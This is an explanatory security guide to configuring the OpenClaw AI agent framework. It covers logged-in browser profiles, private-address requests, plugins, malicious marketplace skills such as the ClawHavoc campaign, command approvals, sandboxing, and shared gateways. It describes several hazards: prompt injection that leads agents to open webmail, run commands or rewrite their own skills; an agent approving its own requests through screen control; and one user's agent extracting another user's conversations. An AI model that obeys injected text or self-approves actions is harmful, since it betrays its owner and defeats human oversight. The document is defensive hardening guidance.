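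*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. It places 28 under plugins and skills, and 69 under the part that runs tools, which includes the browser. These counts partly reflect where researchers looked, and many of the 69 have nothing to do with browsing. Still, most flaws in a feature, including those nobody has found yet, don't affect an owner who has never switched it on.

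The usual objection is that people install an agent to do things. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* acknowledges that the program needs passwords, browser cookies and files to work as designed. An owner who is refused whenever she asks for something ordinary may switch everything on at once and leave it on. OpenClaw's maintainers also give convenience some weight, describing running commands without an approval prompt as "intentional UX".

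This is a good objection to a default that offers only "on" and "off", but it is weaker where the owner can easily switch on the one thing she needs. If OpenClaw's browser blocks her office wiki because the wiki has a private address, she can add one line that either makes an exception for that hostname or opens the whole private network, using a setting called dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork. If she finds only the second option, she gains nothing from the strict default. There seem to be no published figures on how often owners of agent gateways choose the broader setting.

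### A browser that is already logged in

A browser profile holds a user's cookies, history and saved passwords. When the user logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie and accepts later requests that carry it. An agent using that profile can then access the account without the password or the code from the user's phone. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* (as of September 2026) therefore tells operators to treat browser profiles as sensitive and to keep the agent out of their everyday profile.

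The owner might ask her agent when a parcel will arrive. If the agent uses her everyday browser profile, it can open the courier's site, but also her webmail, her bank and the firm's payroll. Text on the tracking page could direct it to any of these sites. Webmail is probably the most dangerous, because other services send password-reset links there.

OpenClaw can also connect to the Chrome window the owner already has open. OpenClaw warns that the agent can then act as her wherever that Chrome is logged in, even though she can watch it. With the Chrome extension, she chooses between "All tabs", which exposes nearly every ordinary tab, and "Selected tabs", which exposes only those in an OpenClaw tab group. OpenClaw moved existing pairings to "Selected tabs" but recommends "All tabs" for new ones. "All tabs" is convenient, but it lets the agent reach a bank tab she left open the day before.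 "Selected tabs" is the better choice, although sharing a single webmail tab still gives the agent access to the whole mailbox.

### Requests to private addresses

A browser on the gateway's machine sends requests from inside the owner's network, so it can open pages that nobody can reach from the internet, such as the router's settings page or an internal wiki. These pages may have a weak password or none. On a rented server, the browser may also reach an internal address where the hosting company supplies credentials to the machine.

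An attacker who gets the agent to open such an address has sent a request that he couldn't send himself. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), another case of the confused deputy problem.

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's browser refuses private, internal and special-use addresses by default. The operator can list exceptions under `allowedHostnames`, but entries in `blockedHostnames` override them. Blocking a whole domain takes two entries, because a pattern such as `*.example.com` doesn't cover `example.com` itself. OpenClaw's sample configuration includes localhost among the exceptions, so anyone who copies it unchanged lets the agent's browser open services on its own machine, some of which may trust any local connection.

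The strict default is fairly new. According to GitLab's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), published on 17 April, the policy had previously allowed private addresses unless the operator changed it. Other advisories concern ways around the check:

- GitLab's *GHSA-vr5g-mmx7-h897* (2026) reports that interacting with a page could lead the browser to a new address without the normal check.
- GitLab's *GHSA-527m-976r-jf79* (2026) reports that the routes for interacting with an existing browser session skipped the policy.
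- GitLab's *GHSA-hcm3-8f6r-6xwg* (2026), from July, reports that debugging and export routes could reuse a tab already open on a blocked address.

The developers had checked some ways of reaching a page but missed others. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same pattern across OpenClaw, where each part of the code does its own checks instead of relying on one shared boundary, so more gaps of this kind are likely.

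The browser now checks an address before going there directly. While the agent clicks or types, and for a short time afterwards, OpenClaw also intercepts page loads from forbidden addresses before the request is sent, then checks where the browser ended up. OpenClaw says this isn't a firewall. Redirects, the first request from a pop-up window, some background traffic and page code that runs later can all get past it. The last check may catch the visit, but only after the request has been sent, which is too late if the request changed a router's settings. An owner who needs complete prevention has to restrict the network outside the browser, for example with a proxy that permits only certain sites.

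### Scripts and control ports

The browser tool can also run JavaScript in the open page, which helps when a page is awkward to read or click through. The script can read the page's contents and send requests to the site under the owner's login.

Under OpenClaw's trust model, script evaluation is an intentional operator capability, so the maintainers don't count its mere existence as a flaw. That is reasonable, because an agent that can click "Transfer" already has much of the same power. But as with the owner-only tools, the language model makes the request rather than the operator, possibly just after reading a stranger's page. An agent that only reads pages doesn't need script evaluation.

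Programs usually control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) over a network port. Anyone who can use that port can open and read pages in the browser profile. They don't have to message the agent, so the sender allowlist and the tool list don't affect them. OpenClaw therefore treats remote browser control as equivalent to operator access to everything the profile can reach.

According to OpenClaw's *Browser security*, the gateway keeps browser control on loopback, and the separate control interface there accepts only the gateway's token or password, not a name supplied by Tailscale or a company login. If the operator hasn't set a secret, the gateway generates one. GitLab describes an earlier flaw in which OpenClaw could start the control server for its sandboxed browser without authentication because the sandbox setup code omitted it.

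Some owners rent a browser from a hosting service, and the address they connect to may contain the access key. A March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's browser documentation shows such an address, key included, in the configuration file, but it is better to follow OpenClaw's security advice and keep long-lived tokens out of configuration files.

OpenClaw recommends pairing a computer as a node over a private network when the browser is on that computer rather than the gateway's. An operator who doesn't need this can turn off browser relaying. The Chrome extension's relay has a newer login method that never sends its permanent key, but in September the relay still accepted the old methods by default to give people time to update. Once every client is up to date, the operator should set allowLegacyAuth to false.

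### A browser for one job

For the parcels, the owner can use the separate profile that OpenClaw provides by default. She should turn off browser sync and the password manager in it, because sync could copy in the logins she is trying to keep out. She then logs in only to the courier, ideally with an account that has no saved card. She should send downloads to a separate folder and treat them as untrusted.

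A proxy that permits only the courier's site would limit the damage further, though many sites load parts of their pages from other domains and break if the proxy blocks those domains. If the tracking page is public, OpenClaw's simpler tool for fetching web pages may be enough without the browser.

### Plugins run inside the gateway

Tool rules limit which tools the model can call, but a plugin's code runs as part of the gateway and can act without a tool call. It may be able to read the configuration, the stored credentials and every incoming message. Denying a plugin's tools hides them from the model, but the plugin keeps running. The tool sandbox doesn't contain the plugin either, because the plugin runs in the gateway's own process. Unless the whole gateway is confined in a container, the only dependable way to restrict a plugin is not to load it.

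OpenClaw's plugins.allow setting lists the plugins that may load. The list helps keep out code that nobody installed, but it doesn't limit what a person can install, because OpenClaw's install command automatically adds the new plugin to the list.

OpenClaw applies a stricter rule to plugins it finds in the agent's workspace. It said in September 2026 that it doesn't run them until someone enables them by name. Without that rule, an agent that can write files in its workspace could add code to the gateway that is supposed to restrict it.

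### Which plugins install without a warning

As of September 2026, the checks depended on where the plugin came from:

| Source | Does OpenClaw warn about the source? | Does it check ClawHub's record of the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled with OpenClaw, or in its official catalogue | No | No |
| Community plugin on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace | No | Yes |
| New package from npm (a public code registry), git repository, local folder or archive, other marketplace | Yes | No |

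Strangers can publish on ClawHub (second row). OpenClaw refuses to install a release that ClawHub has blocked, but if the audit result is "Review", it prints the result and continues. A script can skip the warning in the third row by passing `--force`, which is meant to confirm that somebody has reviewed the source.

Unless a plugin is bundled or a verified first-party plugin, the owner also has to accept a list of its capabilities. The plugin's code will run inside the gateway, so it is safer to assume that the list describes what the plugin can do but doesn't restrict it.

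OpenClaw recommends installing an exact version of a plugin and inspecting its code first. An installed npm plugin doesn't change by itself, because OpenClaw resolves "latest" to a particular version when it installs. But unless the owner used the `--pin` option, the next update can bring in a newer release, which an attacker may have tampered with. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions periodically. When installing npm plugins, OpenClaw doesn't run packages' install scripts, but the plugin's main code still runs when the gateway loads it.

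OpenClaw has no built-in scanner that blocks dangerous plugin code on the owner's machine. An operator can supply one through `security.installPolicy`, which also covers skills. It runs the operator's chosen command after the files arrive but before the installation finishes. The command returns "allow", "warn" or "block". After a warning, a person has to type the plugin's name to continue, or approve it with a separate option. Neither that option nor `--force` overrides a block. A firm could simply block everything except the versions its staff have read.

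### Why a skill folder counts as code

A skill may contain only text, and people are less careful with text than with programs. But the agent treats a skill's text as instructions it should obey. Suwansathit and colleagues describe skills as having operator-level trust. If the agent has a shell, a sentence in a skill can lead it to run a command on the host.

OpenClaw also reloads skills in the middle of a session. When a skill's main file, SKILL.md, changes, the gateway loads the new text on the agent's next turn, without a restart. Pairing a Mac can make more skills available in the same way. Anyone who can write to a skill folder can therefore change what the agent does on its next turn, and OpenClaw tells operators to treat these folders as trusted code.

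The agent may be able to write to the skills folder in its workspace. According to OpenClaw, skills there take precedence over skills of the same name elsewhere. Because the folder is inside the workspace, restricting the file tools to the workspace doesn't by itself protect it. A web page that manipulates the agent once could cause it to alter a skill, which it would then follow in later conversations. An agent that doesn't need to write files shouldn't have the tools for it, and on a shared machine the owner should check which other accounts can write to the folder.

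OpenClaw also tells users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code". This is consistent with the previous advice, because the agent treats whatever it loads as trusted, so the owner has to vet skills before the agent loads them.

### ClawHavoc

At the start of February 2026, Koi Security (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

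These skills had professional-looking documentation, with a prerequisites section containing instructions to download a program or paste a command into a terminal. On a Mac, following them installed Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. The Windows version recorded keystrokes. Koi counted 111 skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools, 57 disguised as YouTube utilities, and 29 with names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program. No gateway setting restrains a program that the owner starts herself, but removing the agent's shell at least prevents the agent from following the same instructions for her.

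The other six skills worked differently. Two were prediction-market tools that did search the market but had a backdoor in the search code, so reading only their installation instructions would not have revealed it. Three used a fake login tool. The last was disguised as a weather skill and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share of the skills Koi had examined fell from about 12% to under 8%. Bitdefender, quoted by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them from one account. That would be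 over 40% of the skills Koi had counted a few days earlier, so the figure may include several versions of the same skill. Koi's numbers are the best to use because they come with the total number of skills examined and, for the first 341 malicious skills, a list of names.

Publishing was easy. VPN Central says that any GitHub account more than a week old could do it.

Carelessness also causes harm. TechInformed reports that the security firm Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283 of them, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials.

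### What the marketplace changed

By 9 February 2026, ClawHub was scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service (Underhill, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). A language model reads each new skill and summarises what its code does. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub approves skills the scan finds benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw calls the scanning "not a silver bullet" because a skill can mislead an agent in ordinary language without containing malware.

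Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two used the prerequisites trick that Koi had described three months earlier, and ClawHub's audit had passed one of them. A third carried 22 MB of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to examine. JFrog, another security firm, had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

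The remaining two contained no ordinary malware. One drew users' agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency token. The other gave financial advice, and before each answer it downloaded a list of products with links that earned its publisher a commission. Scanning this skill or pinning its version would not help much, because the publisher could change the list at any time, and so change the advice, without changing the skill's files.

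Koi and Unit 42 sell protection against this kind of attack, so they have an interest in finding it. But they also named the skills or published digital fingerprints of the files, so others can check their findings. Unit 42 reported five, but that count alone doesn't show how often the scanners fail.

The checks have since changed again. In May, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* described VirusTotal's results as supplementary data for ClawHub's own review. By November, the current version listed two scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, and a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. ClawHub compares a skill's stated purpose with the access it requests. It publishes a risk level, based on how much power the skill has, and a separate status from "Pass" to "Malicious". A publishing tool that does only what it states can still get "Review" with medium risk, because it can post from the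 user's account.

According to the November version, Tencent's scanner couldn't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejected any skill that contained them until Tencent fixed the problem. This is encouraging because scanners tend to skip what they can't process, which is how the padded skill got through.

ClawHub also acts against publishers. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes user reports, hidden listings, bans and a daily check for signs of abuse, which can lead to an automatic warning and later to action against the account.

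"Pass" means only that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub doesn't show low-confidence findings to the public. The owner still has to read a skill before she installs it, which usually takes a few minutes because most of it is plain text. If the skill's instructions include downloading something else first, she should find another one. For a small task, she can write the instructions herself.

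## How can local commands and file access be confined?

Some jobs need a shell. If the owner of the small firm wants her agent to rename a folder of scanned invoices or run a backup script, the agent has to run commands on some computer. OpenClaw has three controls over those commands, which are easy to confuse because any of them can make a command fail:

| Question | Control |
|---|---|
| Can the agent request a command? | Tool rules |
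| Does the command run, and must a person approve it first? | Execution policy |
| Where does it run? | Sandbox setting |

Tool rules, sandboxing and approvals are separate controls, and setting one doesn't change the others. A command that the owner approved can still delete any file the gateway's account can delete, and a sandboxed command may run without anyone seeing it first. Tool rules take priority, so if the operator has denied `exec`, OpenClaw's tool for running commands, neither an approval nor a chat command restores it.

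### Execution modes

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* (as of November 2026) lists five modes for commands that run outside a sandbox:

| Mode | Commands on the allowlist | All other commands |
|---|---|---|
| deny | Don't run | Don't run |
| allowlist | Run | Don't run, and nobody gets a prompt |
| ask | Run | A person decides |
| auto | Run | A reviewing model decides or asks a person |
| full | Run | Run |

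In auto mode, a language model reviews each command that isn't on the allowlist. It can let the command run once if the risk is low or medium, refuse it and give the agent a reason, or ask a person. After three refusals in a row on the gateway, a person has to decide. Auto mode saves the owner many prompts, but text that manipulated the agent might manipulate the reviewer too.

The default is "full", with no prompts. The maintainers consider running without prompts a deliberate convenience because, they say, OpenClaw serves one trusted operator or a team whose members trust each other. The main objection is that the model, not the operator, writes the commands. In April 2026, the maintainers accepted much the same argument about configuration changes.

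The objection is convincing for any agent that reads outside text, as most do. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (as of November 2026) itself recommends allowlists over full mode where possible. An owner can switch to an allowlist with the "cautious" preset (the opposite of "yolo"), which runs allowlisted commands, asks about the rest and refuses them if nobody can answer.

The policy is stored both in the gateway's configuration and in an approvals document on the machine that runs the command. OpenClaw normally applies the stricter of the two, so an owner who turns off a prompt in one may still see it because the other requires it. The command `openclaw exec-policy show` displays the combined policy for the local machine.

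An operator with admin rights can override the stricter approvals document for a single session by setting that session to "Full access". According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* (as of November 2026), this mode also lets the agent make administrative changes through the `openclaw` tool, such as installing a plugin, even if the operator has denied it the shell. Setting `autoApproveChanges` to false keeps those changes under human review. Tightening a session's mode mid-task cancels pending approvals but doesn't undo completed changes.

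Prompts also need somebody to answer them. If a scheduled job tries to run an unlisted command, the gateway sends the request to connected dashboards and apps, but never to a chat channel. If no dashboard or app is connected, it refuses the command immediately. The owner can choose "Always allow" for a job, which covers only that job's exact command, folder and environment. Even a one-byte change brings the prompt back. The permission lasts until the owner revokes it, unless the operator has set an expiry period.

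### Command allowlists

Each agent has its own list of permitted commands. An entry can be a bare name, such as `rg` for a search program, or a full path. A bare name matches only when the agent calls the program by that name alone, so an `rg` entry doesn't let the agent use a path to run a file called `rg` in its own folder. A full path is stricter because it identifies one location on the disk.

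An allowlist entry normally permits every argument. An entry for a search program therefore lets the agent search, while one for Python lets it do nearly anything, because Python runs whatever program it receives. The operator can add an argument pattern so that the entry permits only `python3 safe.py`. This fails if the list also contains a plain entry for `python3`, since OpenClaw falls back on the broader entry. The pattern also checks only the script's name, so an agent that can edit `safe.py` can change what the permitted command does.

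Interpreters such as Python can also run a short program typed directly into the command. OpenClaw's `strictInlineEval` setting sends the commands of this kind that it recognises to a reviewer or a person, even when the interpreter is on the allowlist. The setting is off by default, and some full-access sessions skip it.

Choosing "Always allow" for an ordinary command creates an entry that covers only the exact arguments in the folder where the owner approved them. This is much narrower than the entries most people write by hand. Entries saved before version 2026.8.1 weren't tied to a folder, and OpenClaw stopped applying them after the upgrade.

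When the `autoAllowSkills` setting is on, nodes treat every program as allowlisted if a known skill refers to it. An owner who installs a skill then extends her allowlist without reviewing the programs added, so the setting is best left off.

An allowlist that matches a command's text can also interpret that text differently from the shell. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) records this problem in an earlier version of OpenClaw.

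### What an approval covers

Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 report.py` and the owner chooses "Allow Once". OpenClaw ties that approval to the exact command, its arguments, the working folder and the program file. Just before launch, it checks that the command name still resolves to the same program file. If that file is writable, it also checks that the contents haven't changed.

OpenClaw also tries to stop someone from showing the owner a harmless script and replacing it after approval. If `report.py` changes between the approval and the launch, the command doesn't run. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one local file to check, an approval isn't enough to run the command.

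OpenClaw's file checks, which it describes as best-effort, don't cover everything a script loads or what it does. For example, `report.py` may import other files. The owner can also learn very little about a script's contents from its name. Once the owner approves the command, it can read and change whatever the gateway's account can, because an approval adds no file restrictions.

Approvals don't separate users from one another. OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong boundaries. Approval prompts help catch mistakes that a person can recognise, such as a command to delete the wrong folder. They become less useful as their number grows, since an owner who sees forty a day will probably stop reading them.

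On a Mac, an agent that can control the mouse might approve its own request. To prevent this, OpenClaw hides its approval panels from its own screen-control tool's screenshots and blocks that tool's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. Browser automation and other companies' control tools can get around this protection, so OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted computer control for a model the owner doesn't trust.

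### Which sessions the sandbox covers

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, regardless of how the command is written or who approved it. OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default in May 2026. It was still off by default in late October, according to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, after the release of OpenClaw 2.0 in August.

The operator can run every session in a container ("all") or every session except the agent's main one ("non-main"). "Non-main" suits someone who wants her own chats to run on the host and group chats to run in a container. If more than one person can message the agent, "all" is safer, because other people's direct messages also join the main session by default.

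A separate setting controls how many containers there are:

| Scope | Containers |
|---|---|
| agent (default) | One for each agent, shared by its sessions |
| session | One for each session |
| shared | One for all sandboxed sessions |

With one container per agent, a file left behind in one conversation can turn up in another. Using one container per session avoids this. The shared scope ignores an operator's container settings for individual agents, so a stricter rule for one agent stops working without warning.

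An operator with admin rights can exempt a single chat from the sandbox, and the exemption survives restarts. A team can prevent this for a colleague by giving them a named role that requires a sandbox. Nobody can then exempt that colleague's new sessions, and their commands don't run if the container is unavailable.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (as of May 2026) says sandboxing is "not a perfect security boundary" but still limits the damage when the model "does something dumb". That seems fair, since the gateway and its credentials stay outside the container, and an ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.

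### Which files the agent can reach

Within a sandbox, the `workspaceAccess` setting controls whether the agent can see its usual workspace. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* (as of October 2026) gives three values:

| Value | The agent's workspace | Can the agent write files? |
|---|---|---|
| none (default) | Hidden | Yes, in a private sandbox folder |
| ro | Readable | Not in the workspace; the file-changing tools are off |
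| rw | Readable and writable | Yes, in the workspace itself |

The value "none" hides the workspace but still lets the agent create and change files in its private folder, so it is not the strictest value in every respect. For an agent that should read existing documents but not change them, "ro" is the right value.

The operator can also mount other host folders into the container, and `workspaceAccess` doesn't affect them. According to the May 2026 documentation, a mounted folder is writable unless the operator adds `:ro`. An operator who sets the workspace to read-only but mounts the accounts folder without that suffix gives the agent write access to the accounts.

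As of September 2026, the locations OpenClaw refuses to mount included system folders such as `/etc` and `/proc`, folders where people keep SSH keys and cloud credentials, and the Docker socket, which lets a program control Docker and effectively the whole host. OpenClaw follows symbolic links (files that point to another location) before it checks, so a link to a blocked folder is refused too. Operators shouldn't rely on this denylist to catch every careless mount, because the published version doesn't include `~/.openclaw`, where the gateway keeps its own settings.

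Without a sandbox, the operator can confine the file tools to the workspace with `tools.fs.workspaceOnly`. The `apply_patch` tool has a similar setting, `tools.exec.applyPatch.workspaceOnly`. In September, OpenClaw described `apply_patch` as confined to the workspace by default, but by mid-November OpenClaw described it as able to change files elsewhere. The default may have changed in between, so explicitly setting the option to true is safer.

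Neither of these two settings restricts shell commands.

### Outbound network access

OpenClaw can run containers locally with either Docker or Podman, and by default the containers have no network connection. A manipulated command can read the files in its container but can't send them over the network. It also doesn't inherit the gateway's environment variables, which often hold keys.

Owners usually discover that the container has no network access when a skill fails to install a package. The quick fix is to connect the container to a network permanently. Building a container image that already includes the package takes longer, but the agent then doesn't need the connection. OpenClaw blocks two of the riskier network options, sharing the host's network and joining another container's. An operator can override the second block with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

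The network restriction covers only the container that runs commands. The sandboxed browser runs in a separate container with its own network, so an agent whose commands have no network access may still be able to open web pages. Tools that send messages also keep working because they use the gateway's connections. If the operator runs the sandbox on another machine over SSH, only that machine's network limits apply.

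### Elevated execution

Elevated execution lets a sandboxed agent run a command outside the sandbox when a task, such as restarting a service, must run on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Elevated mode* (as of November 2026), this works only if the operator has enabled the feature and listed the requester for that channel. Elevated execution can't restore a denied `exec` tool or override a role that requires a sandbox.

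Outside the container, the ordinary execution policy applies, which by default gives full access without prompts. An owner who turned on the sandbox may have left that default in place because her agent's commands ran in the container. The first elevated command would then run on the host without anyone's approval. She should set the policy to ask or deny even if she expects every command to stay in the sandbox.

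Like the sender allowlist, the list of permitted requesters identifies only who started the turn. In OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the agent could request elevation when it requested a command, so an injected instruction might cause it to do so during the owner's turn. The list can also match display names, so account IDs are safer here too. An agent that never needs the host shouldn't have elevation, and the operator can turn it off for a single agent.

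### Commands on paired nodes

A node command runs on the node's own machine, so a container on the gateway's host doesn't confine it. The command is subject to both the gateway's list of node commands it may relay and the node's own approvals document, which by default allows everything without a prompt.

The gateway's list matches only the name of a node command, such as `system.run`, which runs programs, and not the shell text inside the request. Denying `system.run` blocks running programs that way on every node, but the gateway can still use a phone's camera. To run programs on one laptop but not another, the owner has to set the second laptop's own policy to deny.

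When a command for a node needs approval, OpenClaw first prepares and stores the complete request. After the approval, the gateway sends the stored version and discards later edits to the command or folder. If the environment variables have changed, it refuses the request. The check on program files is weaker for some commands that run through a shell on a node, because it may not cover a program that changes while the request awaits approval.

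To end remote execution completely, OpenClaw advises setting the node's policy to deny and then removing the pairing.

### Limits applied from outside

All these limits are OpenClaw's own settings, so someone with admin rights can turn most of them off. CVE-2026-25253 gave attackers those rights, but a limit enforced by another system would still have applied.

Docker (2026) describes one such arrangement, which runs all of OpenClaw in a small virtual machine called a Docker Sandbox. The virtual machine has its own kernel, and its outbound connections pass through a proxy on the host that allows only destinations permitted by a rule. The proxy also adds the model provider's key to each request, so the key never enters the virtual machine. A manipulated agent therefore can't steal the key, although it can presumably still use it to run up charges.

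Inside the virtual machine, the agent has full administrator rights and can install any software. That is reasonable if the boundary around the machine is sound, but file access still depends on how the owner sets up the machine. According to Docker, one mode gives the agent a private copy of a code repository and mounts the original read-only, while another shares the working folder with write access. In the second mode, the agent can damage the owner's files without escaping the virtual machine.

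NVIDIA's NemoClaw follows the same principle, applying file and network policy from outside the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a lighter version. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user defines which files and web domains commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on each command and every program it starts. Most commands can then run without a prompt, which also avoids the problem of owners who stop reading prompts.

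These claims come from the companies that make the products. Simon Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account. An outside boundary also doesn't control what the agent sends through a permitted connection. For example, an agent that may contact the firm's email provider can still email the wrong person.

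OpenClaw's gateway can also run in an ordinary container, but it then needs the host's Docker socket to start containers for the tool sandbox. Anyone who takes over the gateway could use that socket to control the host, which defeats much of the purpose of putting the gateway in a container.

### An agent that only reads documents

Suppose the owner wants an agent that answers questions about her contracts. It should read them, but never change them or send them anywhere. She puts copies in a folder of their own and gives the agent this configuration, which combines two of OpenClaw's published examples:

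```json5
{
  agents: {
    entries: {
      reader: {
        workspace: "~/contracts-for-agent",
        sandbox: {
          mode: "all",
          backend: "docker",
          scope: "session",
          workspaceAccess: "ro",
          docker: {
            readOnlyRoot: true,
            tmpfs: ["/tmp", "/var/tmp", "/run"],
            network: "none",
            capDrop: ["ALL"],
          },
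        },
        tools: {
          profile: "coding",
          allow: ["read"],
          deny: ["write", "edit", "apply_patch", "exec", "process", "browser"],
          exec: { mode: "deny" },
          elevated: { enabled: false },
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

This limited agent uses the coding profile because the messaging and minimal profiles don't include the `read` tool. The allow list then removes every tool except `read`. The deny list changes nothing for now, but it protects the owner if somebody later widens the allow list.

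In the sandbox section, `readOnlyRoot` makes the container's system files read-only. The three `tmpfs` folders stay writable because many programs need temporary space. `capDrop` removes system privileges that this agent doesn't need.

If one of the contracts contains injected instructions, this is how the two layers would respond:

| The text tells the agent to | With this configuration | If somebody later restores the tool |
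|---|---|---|
| Change a contract | It has no tool for this | The read-only workspace rejects the change |
| Run a program | It has no shell | The program runs in a container without a network |
| Message the contract to a stranger | It has no message tool | The sandbox doesn't stop it |

The last row shows why the allow list matters even with a strict sandbox. Web search and page-fetching tools may carry the same risk. They aren't on OpenClaw's list of sandboxed tools, so the owner should assume they use the gateway's connection.

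She should check the result with `/tools` in the agent's session and with `openclaw sandbox explain --agent reader`, which prints the sandbox mode, the workspace access and the tools that remain. If `read` is missing, the sandbox's own tool list or a global rule has probably removed it.

The injected text can still make the agent give her a false summary, so she should check important clauses herself. Whenever the agent reads a contract, the gateway also sends the contract's text to the model's provider. The container's lack of network access doesn't prevent this, because the gateway connects to the provider from outside the container. If the contracts mustn't leave the building, she needs a model that runs on her own hardware.

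## What goes wrong when people who do not trust each other share a gateway?

The contract reader suits the owner because every document it can open is already hers. If she lets a subcontractor message the same agent, he can ask what she pays his competitors, and the agent has the access to answer him. The container and the short tool list don't prevent this, because they restrict the agent the same way no matter who is asking.

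According to OpenClaw's trust model (as of September 2026), everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the owner has delegated to it. That authority covers whatever files, accounts and devices the agent can use. CertiK, a security firm, compares running such an agent to managing a privileged employee. On a shared gateway, the agent takes instructions from several people and can't reliably keep one person's information from another.

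OpenClaw therefore supports one trust boundary per gateway, either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. A fair test is whether each member would let the others read their conversations and use the agent's accounts.

People who would fail that test still have ordinary reasons to share a gateway. The blogger liyouqi writes that friends asked him for an agent like his. He didn't want to pay for many cloud servers or maintain many nearly identical agents, so he tried to serve everyone from one gateway.

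### One user asks for the other's conversation

Suppose Maya and Tom are freelance designers who sometimes bid for the same work. A friend runs one OpenClaw gateway for both of them. Each messages a separate agent on Telegram, and neither can log in to the gateway. On Monday, Maya uses her agent to work out her price for a museum job. On Tuesday, Tom asks his agent to show him Maya's conversation about the museum.

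The gateway accepts Tom's message because he is an approved sender. His agent can use `sessions_list` or `sessions_search` to find Maya's session, and then `sessions_history` to read it. Before returning the transcript, the gateway checks two settings. As of September 2026, `tools.sessions.visibility` is "all" by default, which covers every session on the gateway, and `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` is true, which lets one agent reach another's sessions. Both checks pass, so the gateway returns the transcript and Tom reads Maya's price.

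Tom didn't need a software flaw or an injected instruction. The model might refuse his request, but nothing else in the default configuration would stop him. Using dmScope to give each sender a separate session doesn't help, because dmScope controls which conversation a message joins, not which conversations the session tools can read.

The friend can narrow the visibility setting. The result depends partly on whether Maya and Tom share an agent:

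| tools.sessions.visibility | What the session tools reach | Tom reads Maya's session if they share an agent | Tom reads it if they have separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| self | The current session | No | No |
| tree | The current session and those it started | No | No |
| agent | All of that agent's sessions | Yes | No |
| all (default) | Every session on the gateway | Yes | Yes, unless agent-to-agent access is off or restricted |

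The setting limits only the session tools. If Tom's agent has an unconfined shell, it may still be able to read the saved conversations from disk.

OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (February 2026) reports that when several people shared an agent, the session tools could expose one person's transcripts to another. It rates the problem 6.9 out of 10 but says it matters little to most installations, which have one agent or trusted users. Version 2026.2.15 introduced the visibility setting with "tree" as its default, which was narrower than the current default. According to a copy of OpenClaw's February documentation, even the "all" setting didn't give access to another agent's sessions until the operator allowed agent-to-agent access.

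By September both defaults were wide. An owner who read the February advisory and updated might reasonably believe that "tree" still applies, so it is safer to set the value explicitly. When an ordinary gateway has several agents, OpenClaw's audit command reports the wide defaults only as information, but it raises this to a warning if it finds signs that the gateway's users may not trust each other.

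### Whose sandbox matters

Maya might ask the friend to run her agent in a sandbox, but this wouldn't hide her conversation from Tom's agent. The gateway stores her transcript outside the container, and the sandbox limits only the calls that her own agent makes. OpenClaw restricts a sandboxed session to itself and the sessions it has started, which protects other people from that session:

| Tom's session runs | Maya's session runs | Can Tom's agent read hers by default? |
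|---|---|---|
| On the host | On the host | Yes |
| On the host | In a sandbox | Yes |
| In a sandbox | On the host | No |
| In a sandbox | In a sandbox | No |

Sandboxing Tom's agent stops it from reading Maya's transcript, but every unsandboxed agent on the gateway still can. If the friend also runs a studio agent on the host for booking the meeting room, and Tom can message it, he can ask that agent for the transcript instead. The protection depends on sandboxing every agent that anyone other than Maya can message. The sandbox is off by default, so an ordinary gateway starts in the situation described in the first row.

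An operator can also lift the restriction by changing the sessionToolsVisibility setting to "all". Its default in the February documentation is "spawned", which limits sandboxed sessions to their own tree.

### Agents that message each other

With the default settings, Tom's agent can also use sessions_send to message Maya's agent, which may then act with Maya's tools. If Maya's agent can read her email, Tom's agent could ask it for her client list.

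OpenClaw labels such messages as data from another session to distinguish them from messages sent by the receiving model's user. Like the markers around outside content, this label can't guarantee that the model will treat them differently. According to OpenClaw's June 2026 documentation, the two agents can then keep replying to each other for up to five turns by default, or up to twenty if the operator raises the limit, so a refusal on the first turn may not end the exchange.

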